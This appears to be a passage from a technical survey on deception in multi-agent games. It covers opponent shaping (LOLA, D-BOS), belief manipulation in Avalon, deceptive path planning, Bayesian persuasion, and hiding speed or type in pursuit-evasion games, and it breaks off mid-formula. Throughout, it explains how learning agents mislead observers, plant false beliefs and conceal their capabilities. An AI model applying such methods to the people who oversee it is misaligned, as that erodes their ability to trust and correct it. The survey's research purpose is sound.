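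$$V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)\approx V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)+(\Delta\theta_2)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

The step Δθ₂ is the change that most quickly increases agent 2's own reward, V₂. It depends on θ₁, so agent 1 can adjust its policy to influence what agent 2 learns. To do this, agent 1 has to calculate how the gradient of V₂ with respect to θ₂ changes with θ₁. This second derivative has an entry for every pair of weights, one from each network.

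The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows the effect of the extra term. Each player loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 3. Ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to the −2 of constant defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and 81% of their policies matched tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. Against tit-for-tat, the other player does better by cooperating, so its next learning step moves towards cooperation.

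LOLA needs the other agent's weights. In a two-player coin game, where taking a coin of the other player's colour hurts that player, LOLA agents learned to take coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate each other's weights from behaviour, the figure fell to about 60%. Foerster and colleagues point out that many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so watching an agent cannot reveal which set it has.

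LOLA also assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the result "arrogant" behaviour, because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) shows that this can push LOLA agents away from stable solutions, and prevents it partly by restoring a term that LOLA had dropped. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) does without LOLA's derivatives. Its language-model agent plays repeated games against a learning opponent, guided by running summaries of both sides' moves.

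Sane and colleagues show that LOLA and D-BOS are versions of one calculation. Let η be whatever state of the opponent the agent is trying to change, and J be the agent's objective. Then

$$\nabla_{\theta_1}J=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_1}+\left(\nabla_{\theta_1}\eta\right)^{\top}\nabla_\eta J$$

The first term is the direct effect of changing the agent's policy, and the second is its effect through the opponent.

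| | LOLA | D-BOS |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent state η | Network weights | Belief about the agent's role |
| How η changes | A learning step | Bayes' rule |
| Numbers to track | One for each weight | One fewer than the number of roles, for each observer |
| What the agent needs to know | The opponent's weights, rewards and learning rule | How each role behaves and what the observer sees |

With two roles, a belief is a single number, so an agent can easily track the beliefs of several observers. The derivative of Bayes' rule is a short formula that does not involve the opponent's network. D-BOS calculates beliefs instead of learning how they change, so it doesn't need the belief labels that Zhao's networks learn from.

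D-BOS makes a strong assumption about how observers think and act. The opponents in the experiments are trained policies that may not contain anything like the belief that D-BOS tracks. Sane and colleagues prove that the agent's policy affects an opponent's choices only through the opponent's belief if the opponent mixes its responses to each role in proportion to that belief, and if those responses don't depend on the agent's policy. The first condition excludes Zhao's thief, which always flees the stranger it suspects most, although the police agent still influences the thief through its belief. An opponent that keeps training against the agent breaks the second condition because its responses will change. D-BOS doesn't anticipate those changes, unlike planners that model an observer's retraining.

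### How errors build up

D-BOS relies on the agent's estimate of what each observer sees. Let ε be the largest error this estimate causes in the log-probability of an action. If the estimated belief starts out correct, the errors in the role probabilities add up to at most 2kε after k updates. With two roles and ε = 0.1, each probability can be off by at most 0.1 after one update and 0.5 after five.

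Sane and colleagues also bound the error in the gradient:

$$\left\|\nabla_\theta \hat L-\nabla_\theta L\right\|\le\frac{C\,S}{b_{\min}^{2}}\left(k^{2}\,\varepsilon\,G+k\,H\,\max_t\left\|o_t-\hat o_t\right\|\right)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L, L̂ | The critic's value with its sign reversed, using the true and the estimated beliefs |
| o, ô | What the observer thinks the agent sees, and the agent's estimate of this |
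| b_min | The smallest probability the observer gives to any role |
| S | How sharply the critic's value or its slope changes with the beliefs, whichever is larger |
| G, H | The size of the policy's gradient, and how sharply it changes with the observation |
| C | 22 times the number of roles, minus 18 |

The gradient's error is limited by how badly the agent misjudges the observer's view, multiplied by factors that grow with the length of the window and the observer's certainty. The first term of this limit grows with the square of the window's length, so going from one update to five multiplies it by 25. This is because a longer window has more steps at which the policy affects the final belief, and the error in that belief has more time to build up.

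The factor 1/b_min² comes from the logarithm in the belief update. An error of 0.001 changes the logarithm of a probability by about 0.002 if the probability is 0.5, but by about 0.1 if it is 0.01. Lowering b_min from 0.5 to 0.01 makes the bound 2,500 times larger.

The actual error need not grow like this. The proof separately bounds each action's effect on the next belief and that belief's effect on the final one. Multiplying the two effects cancels the terms in 1/b, because k Bayesian updates are equivalent to one softmax of the summed log-probabilities. For exact Bayesian updates, the bound therefore overstates how large the error can get when the observer is confident. A more certain problem is that a confident observer barely responds. The slope b(1 − b) is 0.25 at a belief of 0.5 but only 0.01 at 0.99, so even a small absolute error can exceed the gradient. Sane and colleagues' method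 can mix each belief with a uniform one to keep it away from zero, and a more stable version of the method ignores windows that end in near-certainty.

### Revealing a role to allies while hiding it from enemies

An agent with both allies and enemies may need to inform some observers and mislead others with the same action. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, show when this is possible. A truck has to deliver two packages out of four. Two of the four are at factory A and the other two are at factory B. A friendly observer can tell which factory each loaded package came from, but an enemy cannot tell the packages apart. If the truck takes one package from each factory, the friend can only narrow the delivery to four possible pairs. If it takes both from factory A, the friend knows exactly which packages they are, while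 the enemy still cannot rule out any of the six possible pairs.

Kulkarni and colleagues score a plan by subtracting the number of goals the friend still considers possible from the number the enemy does, then dividing the difference by one less than the total number of goals. Taking both packages from A scores (6 − 1)/5 = 1, the maximum, and taking one from each scores 0.4. The truck can reveal more to the friend than to the enemy only because they see different things and it knows what each can see. If both had the same sensors, the friend could learn nothing that the enemy did not.

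Differences in what players already know can also help. Carminati and colleagues describe a game in which two good players and one bad player elect a winner after talking in public. The bad player can claim to be good, so the good team wins at most two-thirds of the time. But if the two good players' role cards carry different labels, each can announce its own. The bad player can copy at most one label, so at least one good player's claim is unique, and the good team always wins by electing that player.

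D-BOS has two ways to estimate what observers see. In canonical mode, the agent uses its own observation for everyone, so each action counts as the same evidence for every observer, although their earlier beliefs may differ. In estimated mode, a network predicts each observer's view. It learns from the observers' actual observations, which the simulator supplies during training.

### What the experiments found

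Sane and colleagues compared D-BOS with ordinary PPO and with PPO plus the BBM bonus in three games. The first is *Rescue the General*, where the agent plays red. The second is a five-player version of *Avalon* with two spies and three resistance players. A leader proposes a team for each mission, everyone votes on it, and any spy on the team may sabotage the mission. The first side to win three missions wins the game. Players cannot chat, so they can reveal their roles only through proposals, votes and sabotage.

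The third game is a coin game on a five-by-five grid, where three blue players observe a red player. The red player's role, altruistic or selfish, is drawn at random for each 30-step game and determines whether it loses a point for taking a blue coin. The red player also loses 2 points whenever a blue player takes a red coin.

| Method | *Rescue the General*: red's win rate | *Avalon*: spies' win rate | Coin game: red's score |
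|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.101 ± 0.042 | 0.343 ± 0.032 | −4.96 ± 0.15 |
| PPO with BBM bonus | 0.047 ± 0.011 | 0.243 ± 0.098 | −5.31 ± 0.29 |
| D-BOS, k = 1 | 0.185 ± 0.073 | 0.363 ± 0.110 | −5.00 ± 0.25 |
| D-BOS, k = 3 | 0.205 ± 0.138 | 0.423 ± 0.088 | −5.01 ± 0.20 |
| D-BOS, k = 5 | 0.066 ± 0.016 | 0.413 ± 0.039 | −4.23 ± 0.85 |
| D-BOS, k = 1, estimated mode | – | 0.557 ± 0.048 | – |
| D-BOS, k = 3, estimated mode | – | 0.507 ± 0.012 | – |

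The number after each ± is the standard error, which indicates how much the average might vary between sets of training runs. In *Rescue the General*, the best version of D-BOS won twice as often as PPO, but its standard error is larger than the difference in their win rates. The drop at k = 5 fits the prediction that errors build up over longer windows, though *Avalon* shows no such drop. In the coin game, only the k = 5 version scored higher than PPO, and by less than its standard error. Sane and colleagues suggest that belief shaping helps little when roles change every game and movement is the only signal.

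They also conclude that fixed deception bonuses are brittle, since BBM did worse than PPO in both hidden-role games. The evidence for this is weak. In *Avalon*, one of the three BBM runs won 44% of its games, more than any PPO run, while the other two won 15% and 14%. The PPO runs won between 29% and 40%.

The one clear gain is in *Avalon* with estimated mode, where all six runs won between 49% and 65% of their games, more than any PPO or BBM run. Looking further ahead does not explain this gain, because the one-update version did at least as well as the three-update version. In canonical mode, the difference between one update and three is also well within the standard errors.

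The win rates also don't show that the spies were revealing themselves to allies while deceiving enemies. In the standard version of this *Avalon* game, the spies already know who each other are, so they have nothing to reveal. Only a "blind" version removes that knowledge. Estimated mode may help for the simpler reason that canonical mode predicts what resistance players will infer by using the spy's own observation, which includes a marker they can't see that it is a spy. Testing a version with one shared estimate and the marker removed would show how much the separate estimates contribute.

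The comparison includes no other opponent-shaping method. Sane and colleagues left out LOLA and several of its successors because they judged that running them on these networks would take too much compute. The estimated version was also trained with data on other players' private observations, which PPO did not receive.

Carminati and colleagues calculated that the spies win 70% of the time in five-player *Avalon* without special roles when both sides play optimally. Their version lets resistance players exchange private messages, which can only help the resistance. D-BOS's version allows no messages, so the spies there should be able to win at least 70% of the time against an optimal resistance. PPO's spies won only 34% of the time, which suggests that they were playing far below their potential and that D-BOS had a lot of room to improve on them.

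Finally, the reported win rates come from games between each method's spies and the opponents they trained alongside, so a higher win rate could mean better spies or a weaker resistance. Aitchison and colleagues had partly avoided this problem by testing each red player against opponents from all eight of their training runs. Sane and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their agents' strategies would work against unfamiliar opponents.

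## Pursuit and evasion against an opponent that expects deception

An agent's path gives evidence about its destination. An agent that wants to hide its destination can take a less revealing path, but that path is usually longer, and how well it works depends on how the observer interprets movement. Early planners assumed that the observer always interprets movement in the same way, like the thief in Zhao's game. Later work considers observers who know that the agent may be trying to mislead them.

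### Deceiving a fixed observer

In a method by Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, which Rostobaya and colleagues use for comparison, the observer assumes that an agent prefers short routes. If the agent started at s₀ and is now at s, the observer's belief that it is heading for goal g is

$$P(g\mid s)=\frac{b(g)\,e^{\,d(s_0,g)-d(s,g)}}{\sum_{g'}b(g')\,e^{\,d(s_0,g')-d(s,g')}}$$

where b(g) is the prior probability of the goal and d is the shortest distance between two points. The exponent is the progress the agent has made towards the goal.

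Suppose an observer considers two goals equally likely, the true one and a decoy. A step that brings the agent one unit closer to the true goal and one unit further from the decoy raises the observer's belief in the true goal from 0.5 to 0.88. The opposite step lowers it to 0.12, and a step one unit closer to both leaves it at 0.5.

An agent can use this formula to exaggerate by minimising the observer's belief in the true goal, summed over the whole path, which leads it towards the decoy. It can also stay ambiguous by minimising the gap between the observer's beliefs in the two goals, which keeps it heading for both for as long as possible.

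The formula depends only on where the agent started and where it is now, because the length of the route so far is the same for every goal and cancels out. An agent could walk up to the decoy and back to its starting point, and the observer would believe the same thing as at the start. This also makes planning easy, since each location has a fixed score for how much the observer's belief would harm the agent when the agent is there.

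Savas, Verginis and Topcu, in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2022), planned with such scores for agents whose actions have uncertain results. The agent chooses x(s, a), the expected number of times it will take action a in state s, to solve

$$\min_{x\ge 0}\sum_{s,a}c(s)\,x(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a x(s,a)=\mathbb{1}[s=s_0]+\sum_{s',a'}T(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a')$$

Here c(s) is the score, and T gives the probability of each next state. The constraint requires the agent to leave each state as often as it enters it, until it reaches its goal. Everything is linear in x, so a standard linear-programming solver can find the best plan quickly.

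Deceptive plans can fail against an observer who knows how the agent plans. If agents always exaggerate by first moving towards a decoy, the observer can rule out the goal they first approach, which reveals the true goal when there are only two. An ambiguous path reveals less because agents with either goal start out in much the same way. Rostobaya and colleagues add that such planners score the observer's beliefs without considering how the observer will act on them, so they cannot work out how long a detour is worth taking.

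### The limit on misleading a well-informed observer

An agent's type is its fixed private information, such as its role, target or top speed. Suppose an observer knows how each type behaves and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Let p be its prior belief in the agent's true type and q(a) the probability that an agent of that type takes action a. Let m(a) be the probability of a averaged over all types, weighted by the observer's beliefs. Seeing the agent take action a multiplies the observer's belief in the true type by q(a)/m(a), the Bayes factor from the previous section. The agent takes each action with probability q(a), so the average new belief is

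$$\sum_a q(a)\,\frac{p\,q(a)}{m(a)}=p\left(1+\sum_a\frac{\big(q(a)-m(a)\big)^2}{m(a)}\right)$$

The two sides are equal because q and m each add up to one. The sum on the right cannot be negative, so on average the observer's belief in the truth never falls. It stays the same only if the agent's behaviour reveals nothing about its type.

For example, suppose police approach the thief with probability 0.8, other people do so with probability 0.2, and the prior is 0.5.

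| What the stranger does | Thief's new belief that it is police | Probability if police | Probability if a passer-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Does something else | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the stranger is police, the thief's average belief that it is police becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the stranger is a passer-by, the average is 0.32. Over both cases, the average is still 0.5, as Kamenica's rule about posteriors requires.

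The thief's belief still falls to 0.2 one time in five, by luck. But like the spy in the previous section, the police can at best behave exactly like innocent people, which keeps the thief's belief at 0.5.

A thief with an outdated model lacks this protection. If the police switch to 0.2 while the thief still expects 0.8, the thief's average belief falls to 0.32. Zhao's police agent succeeded against a thief with this kind of mistaken model.

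A false prior lowers the observer's initial belief in the truth, but that belief still rises on average because the derivation holds for any p. An agent that plants a false belief before the game therefore gains an advantage that later evidence tends to gradually reduce.

### Changing decisions without lowering belief in the truth

The limit applies to average beliefs, but an influencing agent's success usually depends on what the observer does. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, 2011) shows how different the two can be. In its example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as probable as innocence, and the prior probability of guilt is 0.3.

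The judge acquits everyone if there is no evidence, and convicts only the 30% of defendants who are guilty if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. It points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works, and the prosecutor reports the result honestly.

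The judge's beliefs become more accurate on average. For a guilty defendant, the judge's belief in guilt rises from 0.3 to 0.5. For an innocent one, the average belief in innocence rises from 0.7 to 0.79. Yet the judge now convicts 43% of innocent defendants, up from none without evidence. The prosecutor benefits because the judge convicts once belief in guilt reaches 0.5. The prosecutor uses the investigation to bring as many cases as possible just up to that threshold and clear the rest completely.

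For this to work, the prosecutor has to commit to the investigation in advance and accept its result. A prosecutor who could decide what to report after learning the truth would always report guilt, so the judge would learn nothing from the report and always acquit. In this example, commitment raises the conviction rate from zero to 60%.

A police force can commit itself to a strategy by publishing a patrol schedule, but a single police agent that meets a thief usually can't. The thief sees the agent's steps but not its strategy, so it has to work out which strategy would serve the agent's interests. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium accounts for this reasoning. It is a set of strategies and beliefs in which each strategy is optimal given the beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule, except after a move that no type was supposed to make, where the rule does not apply.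 Deceiving an opponent through movement also takes more time and energy than deceiving it through words alone.

### An attacker with two possible targets

Rostobaya and colleagues calculate such an equilibrium for an attacker that moves through a network towards one of two targets. The defender watches the attacker move and knows the prior probability of each target. After each move, the defender receives resources in proportion to the time the move took. It must assign them to one target and can't take them back. The attacker wants as few resources as possible at its true target when it arrives. If the defender knew the true target, it would assign all its resources there, and the attacker could do no better than take the shortest route.

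Call the more likely target A and the other B. In equilibrium, the defender hedges based on how close the attacker has come to A. If a move takes two minutes and brings the attacker one minute closer to A than it has ever been, the defender assigns that move's resources to A with probability 1/2. If the move makes no new progress towards A, the defender assigns them to B. Over any route to A that avoids B, the new progress adds up to the attacker's starting distance from A, so the expected resources at A are the same for every such route.

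An attacker bound for A thus neither gains nor loses from a detour, so it is willing to take one that helps disguise an attacker bound for B. The B attacker takes the route that works best against the defender's hedge, which may begin by heading towards A. The A attacker sometimes leaves this shared route at an early turning and sometimes stays on it longer. If the prior probabilities are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the A attacker stays with probability 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. The probability that the attacker is bound for A and stays on the shared route is then 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, which equals the probability that it is bound for B. A defender that sees the attacker pass the early turning therefore considers the two targets equally likely and can do no better than hedge.

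The defender's average belief in the truth rises here too. For an A attacker, it rises from 0.6 to 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.67, and for a B attacker, from 0.4 to 0.5. The attacker benefits because the defender must commit resources while still undecided.

In one 10-by-10 grid with obstacles, an attacker targeting A faced an average of 15 units of resources, the same as if the defender had known its target. The average over both types of attacker was 11.4, which implies that an attacker targeting B faced 6. In this equilibrium, only the attacker with the less likely target, B, benefits from deception.

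A defender that used the fixed formula from earlier did slightly worse against the same attacker, averaging 11.0. This comparison understates the risk of a fixed rule because the attacker was still playing against the hedge. An attacker that knew the formula could have chosen a path to exploit it.

Rostobaya and colleagues also generated 200 random 20-by-20 grids at each of several obstacle densities. Against the hedging defender, ambiguous paths did better than exaggerated ones, and both did worse than the equilibrium strategy. With more obstacles, deception became less valuable on average, but its value varied more. Obstacles helped the attacker when they lengthened the shared part of the route and hurt it when they forced the two types' routes to split early. From some starting points there was no useful shared route, so the equilibrium attacker went straight to its target.

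The method depends on simplifying features of the game. Only the attacker has a secret, and both players can calculate the defender's belief from public moves, so neither has to guess what the other believes. The defender also cannot block the attacker's path.

### Beliefs as part of the state

In a more general game, every player can have a secret. Huang and Zhu (2019) study this case in *Dynamic Games of Asymmetric Information for Deceptive Autonomous Vehicles* and in a later version, *A Dynamic Game Framework for Rational and Persistent Robot Deception*. They treat the players' beliefs as part of the state of the game, alongside their positions. At stage k, the lowest expected cost that player i can achieve from then on is

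$$V_i^k(\beta,x,\theta_i)=\min_{u_i}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,g_i^k(x,u,\theta_i)+V_i^{k+1}(\beta',x',\theta_i)\,\big]$$

Here x is the physical state, β contains every player's beliefs, θ_i is player i's type, u lists the players' actions, and g is the cost of the current stage. The average covers random disturbances and the other players' types, weighted by player i's beliefs.

The next beliefs, β′, depend on what the players do, so a player that solves this equation considers how its move will affect the others' beliefs. All the players see the physical state and know everyone's initial beliefs and update rules, so they can calculate all the beliefs. The beliefs therefore don't nest endlessly, as they can in an I-POMDP.

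The equation is hard to solve because the players compute their best actions backwards from the final stage and their beliefs forwards from the first, and each calculation needs the result of the other. The 2019 version therefore introduces bounded belief consistency, in which a level-t player considers how beliefs will change over the next t stages and assumes they stay fixed after that. Huang and Zhu use level 0 for the calculations. The player plans all the remaining stages as if no belief will change, makes one move, updates its beliefs from what it sees, and plans again. The later version uses the same procedure to approximate perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

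With this shortcut, a level-0 planner assumes that its next move will leave its opponent's beliefs unchanged, so it assigns no value to misleading it. Huang and Zhu's evader behaves deceptively because its cost function penalises distance from both of its possible targets until the final stage. The designers built in this ambiguity, so the experiments mainly show how well a pursuer copes with it.

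In those experiments, an evading drone has 40 stages to reach one of two harbours, labelled "Normandy" and "Calais", and a pursuing drone tries to end up close to the evader. The pursuer doesn't know which harbour the evader has to reach, and the evader doesn't know the pursuer's manoeuvrability, or how far it can move for a given effort. The evader first heads for the midpoint between the harbours, then turns towards the real one about halfway through the game because a later turn would take much more effort.

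The pursuer's belief fluctuates while the evader's path is ambiguous. In the main example, a pursuer that starts by favouring the wrong harbour corrects its mistake at around stage 16. It gets close to the evader by the end, whatever its initial belief was.

Huang and Zhu compared this pursuer, which acted on an uncertain belief and corrected it along the way, with two simpler ones. One copied the evader's path one stage behind, and the other waited until it was sure of the harbour before moving. Both also ended up close to the evader, but at a higher total cost. The waiting pursuer's cost grew exponentially with the time it took to identify the harbour, but it exceeded the copying pursuer's cost only when identification took more than 34 of the 40 stages.

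### Planting a false belief before the game

The evader can also try to change the pursuer's initial belief by falsifying the intelligence the pursuer receives before the game. This works well if the pursuer never updates its belief. The more wrong the initial belief, the further the pursuer ends up from the evader and the better the evader does on its objective. If the pursuer learns during the game, the initial belief has much less effect on the final distance. Planting a false belief then backfires, because the evader does slightly worse on its objective when the pursuer starts out more mistaken.

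Bayes' rule in its odds form helps explain why learning has this effect. Let b₀ be the pursuer's initial belief in the true harbour, bₖ its belief after k observations, and r how many times more probable each observation is if that harbour is the target. Then

$$\frac{b_k}{1-b_k}=\frac{b_0}{1-b_0}\,r_1r_2\cdots r_k$$

Suppose each observation is twice as probable under the true harbour as under the alternative. A pursuer whose initial belief in the true harbour is 0.5 needs four observations to become more than 90% sure. If deception has lowered that initial belief to 0.1, the pursuer needs seven, and at 0.01 it needs ten. Each further tenfold reduction adds only three or four observations. Only an initial belief of exactly zero prevents the pursuer from learning. The order of the observations doesn't matter, so later evidence can undo a run of misleading observations.

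When the initial belief in the true harbour was above 0.65, the pursuer's learning reduced the evader's cost as well as its own. Both can benefit because the game isn't zero-sum. Each drone's cost includes its own effort, among other things.

Huang and Zhu define deceivability by how long a player takes to learn the truth. A player has learned it at the first stage from which its error stays below a chosen threshold. The player is deceivable up to stage k if, whatever its initial belief, its probability of learning the truth before stage k is at most some chosen value. In the simulations, the pursuer identified the target sooner when the harbours were further apart. The evader found it harder to distinguish the two types of pursuer when their manoeuvrability was similar. With the less manoeuvrable type at 0.3 and the other between 0.26 and 0.36, it never distinguished them within the 40 stages.

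The pursuer can also deceive the evader about its own manoeuvrability, but this doesn't always help. A less manoeuvrable pursuer benefited from passing as a more manoeuvrable one, because the evader's response let the pursuer identify the harbour sooner and with fewer fluctuations. A more manoeuvrable pursuer gained nothing from passing as a less manoeuvrable one.

Huang and Zhu define the price of deception to measure the overall effect of secrecy. In the later version, it is the players' expected cost when all types are public divided by their expected cost when types are private, with a constant added to both if needed to avoid negative values. The designer chooses how much weight each player's cost gets. Despite its name, a high price is good for the players whose costs are given weight, because a value above 1 means that secrecy lowered their costs. The 2019 version instead divides by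 the costs of one actual run, so its value varies from run to run.

The price exceeded 1 in some simulations, and Huang and Zhu conclude that deception can benefit the deceived player too. In the later version's test, however, the evader never updated its initial belief about the pursuer. The result therefore shows that secrecy can help both players when the observer doesn't learn, but it doesn't show how often secrecy would help both when the observer learns.

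### Hiding a top speed

*Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game* (Mahapatra, Jha and colleagues, 2025) returns to the fast, clumsy car and the slow, nimble pedestrian. Here the pedestrian can walk at two speeds. The car doesn't know the higher one and assumes that the fastest speed it has seen so far is the pedestrian's maximum.

In their example, the car moves at speed 1 and the pedestrian starts to one side of it. The pedestrian's top speed is either 0.2 or 0.3, and the car doesn't know which. If it is 0.2, the car should turn straight towards the pedestrian. If it is 0.3, the car can't turn tightly enough to do that, so it should first turn away to make room and then come back round. A pedestrian that can move at 0.3 therefore starts at 0.2, and the car turns towards it. Just before the car reaches a position from which it could catch the pedestrian directly even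 at full speed, the pedestrian speeds up to 0.3. The car then has to make the detour, and it takes 20 seconds to catch the pedestrian, compared with 17 when it knows the top speed from the start.

The trick fails if the car would turn directly towards the pedestrian at either pedestrian speed, because a false belief about speed is useful only if it changes how the car turns. The car then takes the same time to line up, and every unit of time the pedestrian spends at 0.2 instead of 0.3 reduces its lead by 0.1. When the pedestrian runs at full speed, the car gains on it at 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so each unit of time spent at the lower speed brings capture about 0.14 units sooner. Mahapatra and colleagues prove that the pedestrian can never gain from hiding its speed in this region.

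The car can't protect itself by always assuming that the pedestrian is very fast, because it would then make unnecessary detours when facing slow ones. The three-second delay comes from one example, in which the car never suspects that the pedestrian is deliberately moving slower than it can. The analysis also lets the pedestrian change speed only once.

A more cautious opponent can still struggle when it doesn't know how fast the other agents are. *Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies two attackers trying to cross a line and one faster defender trying to catch them before they reach it. The defender knows only a minimum value for each attacker's top speed. It must choose which attacker to catch first, and the right choice can depend on their true speeds.

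If the defender moves at speed 1, the lowest point that an attacker with top speed v can reach before interception has height

$$Y(v)=\frac{y_A-v^2y_D-v\,r}{1-v^2}$$

where y_A and y_D are the heights of the attacker and the defender above the line, and r is the distance between them. The critical speed is the value of v at which Y is zero. In one of the examples, the defender starts at (0, 5) and an attacker at (−2, 3), which gives a critical speed of about 0.54. An attacker faster than this gets across even if the defender goes straight for it. Wu and colleagues prove that the best order of capture depends on the hidden speeds exactly when both attackers' known minimum speeds are below their critical speeds.

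In that situation, the attackers move at their known minimum speeds and choose directions that don't depend on their true top speeds. The defender learns nothing from watching them, but it must still choose a heading. An attacker's critical speed falls unless the defender's heading stays within a certain angle of the interception course for that attacker. If the two interception courses are too far apart, no heading is close enough to both. For example, if both attackers have a known minimum speed of 0.3 and a critical speed of 0.54, no such heading exists when the courses are more than about 113 degrees apart.

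When the defender lets a critical speed fall, it is betting that the attacker is too slow to take advantage. If the defender is wrong, the attackers switch to full speed and it catches one fewer of them. Otherwise, the attackers have lost nothing, because they speed up before moving slowly could lose them a crossing they could otherwise guarantee.

The attackers benefit because this defender must choose before it has the information to choose well. Unlike the car, it need not believe anything false. With the defender and one attacker in fixed positions, the defender faced this dilemma for a large share of the second attacker's possible positions. The model gives no probabilities for the hidden speeds, so it cannot be used to predict how often the defender would guess wrong.

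### Choosing when to reveal a secret

An agent that hides its ability eventually has to reveal it in order to use it. Milzman and Maity (2026), in *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, calculate the best time to do so. They object that in some earlier work, deception appears only because a hand-written cost function rewards ambiguity. In their game, the informed player is rewarded only for the outcome and for saving effort. The state x changes according to

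$$\dot x=Ax+B^1u^1+B^2(\theta)\,u^2$$

where the dot marks a rate of change, u¹ and u² are the players' efforts, and the matrices A and B describe how the state and those efforts change the state. Player 2's type, θ, determines how effective its efforts are. Player 1 knows the prior probability of each type and can see the product B²u², but not B² or u² separately.

Suppose one type of player 2 moves two units for each unit of effort, and the other moves one unit. Both types can move at speed 1, the first with an effort of 0.5 and the second with an effort of 1. As long as both types would move identically, player 1's belief stays at its prior. The game has no random disturbances that could hide a difference, so player 1 becomes certain of the type as soon as the two would move differently.

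Milzman and Maity prove that every equilibrium of the kind they study has at most two phases. Both types of player 2 first move in the same way, and from the revelation time onwards each plays as it would if its type were public. The researchers find candidate equilibria by looking for the revelation time that gives player 2 the best average result over both types. In a pursuit-evasion example where the players' advantages changed over time, the best revelation time fell between the beginning and the end of the game, so player 2 did better on average by hiding its type for a while than by revealing it at once.

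This average is calculated before player 2 learns its type, and once it does, it may prefer to break the arrangement. The weaker type in the example has to work twice as hard to match the stronger type's speed, and it might do better by revealing its type. Milzman and Maity leave that problem to later work, along with the question of what player 1 should believe after an unexpected move. Until these problems are solved, the calculated value of hiding depends on player 2 being able to commit in advance, as the prosecutor had to.

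## Opponents that reason to a limited depth, learn or grow suspicious

In an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. Finding one can take more computation than a player has available, and a player that stops short of it may lose to one that reasons slightly further. It can also lose by watching the wrong things or learning too slowly. Some designs protect such players without making them reason as deeply as their opponents.

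### One level above the opponent

*Bounded-Rational Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Guan, Maity and colleagues, 2020) replaces equilibrium with level-k reasoning. A level-0 player moves at random, a level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player makes the best reply to a level-1 opponent, and so on up to the player's maximum level. (In I-POMDP research, a level-0 agent plans but treats others as noise, so it resembles level 1 here.) Each player treats its opponent's policy as fixed, so it faces a one-agent planning problem that standard methods solve quickly. If a player's strategy at some level matches its strategy two levels lower, the players have reached an equilibrium, but this is not guaranteed to happen.

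Guan and colleagues' example is a chase on an 18-by-18 grid with obstacles, two exits and random gusts of wind. Both players move at the same speed and see each other's positions. The pursuer wins by catching the evader, and the evader wins by reaching an exit. If only one player crashes, that player loses.

In one game, a level-3 evader heads for the right-hand exit, and the level-2 pursuer takes a shorter route below the obstacles to defend it. The evader then turns left and leaves by the other exit before the pursuer can get back. The pursuer expects a level-1 evader, which has no reason to feint because it thinks the pursuer moves at random. The level-3 evader has computed the pursuer's policy, so it knows which positions will draw the pursuer to the right. Neither player tracks a belief about the other's destination. The feint works because the pursuer has the wrong model of how evaders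 behave, as Zhao's thief had the wrong model of police.

The table shows how often each player won, in per cent, when its opponent stayed at level 2.

| Player's level | Pursuer's wins | Wins by capture | Evader's wins | Wins by escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5 | 36.4 | 47.5 | 35.6 |
| 2 | 47.6 | 38.2 | 52.4 | 42.2 |
| 3 | 51.7 | 45.3 | 53.8 | 45.3 |
| 4 | 50.9 | 43.1 | 52.9 | 44.5 |
| 5 | 51.2 | 42.7 | 53.2 | 44.7 |
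| 6 | 51.1 | 42.9 | 53.1 | 44.2 |

Level 3 does best for both players, as theory predicts, because it is the best reply to level 2, but the advantage is small. Going from level 2 to level 3 gained the pursuer 4.1 points and the evader only 1.4. Each figure comes from 1,500 simulated games and could easily shift by two points by chance, so the evader's gain could be chance. The pursuer's captures rose more clearly, from 38.2% to 45.3%. Reasoning too far did little harm, because the policies barely change at higher levels.

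A player does best one level above its opponent, so it needs to know the opponent's level. Guan and colleagues' players estimate it by choosing, from the levels they can represent, the one that makes the observed moves most probable. A player with a maximum level of 2 can represent only opponents at levels 0 and 1, so it can't recognise a level-3 evader. High-level policies choose the same move in most positions, so even players with higher maximums struggle to tell high levels apart, but a wrong guess between two high levels does little harm.

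Guan and colleagues also let both players adjust during a game. Each assumes that the other's level is constant and plays one level above its latest estimate of that level. In their example, one player has a maximum level of 3 and the other a maximum of 5. The levels swing widely at first, then settle with one player at its maximum and the other one level above it. The paper's text and caption disagree about which player ended up higher, but under the rule it can only be the one with the higher maximum, because the other has no levels left.

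### Evidence the observer does not look for

Guan's players see the whole board. A player with limited sensors has to choose what to look at, and its choice depends on what it expects. Karabag, Milzman and Topcu (2025), in *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness*, study a defender that can use only some of its sensors at each step. The defender picks sensors that make this sum small:

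$$\sum_s H(\mathbb{1}_s\mid\text{readings})\,\Delta(s)$$

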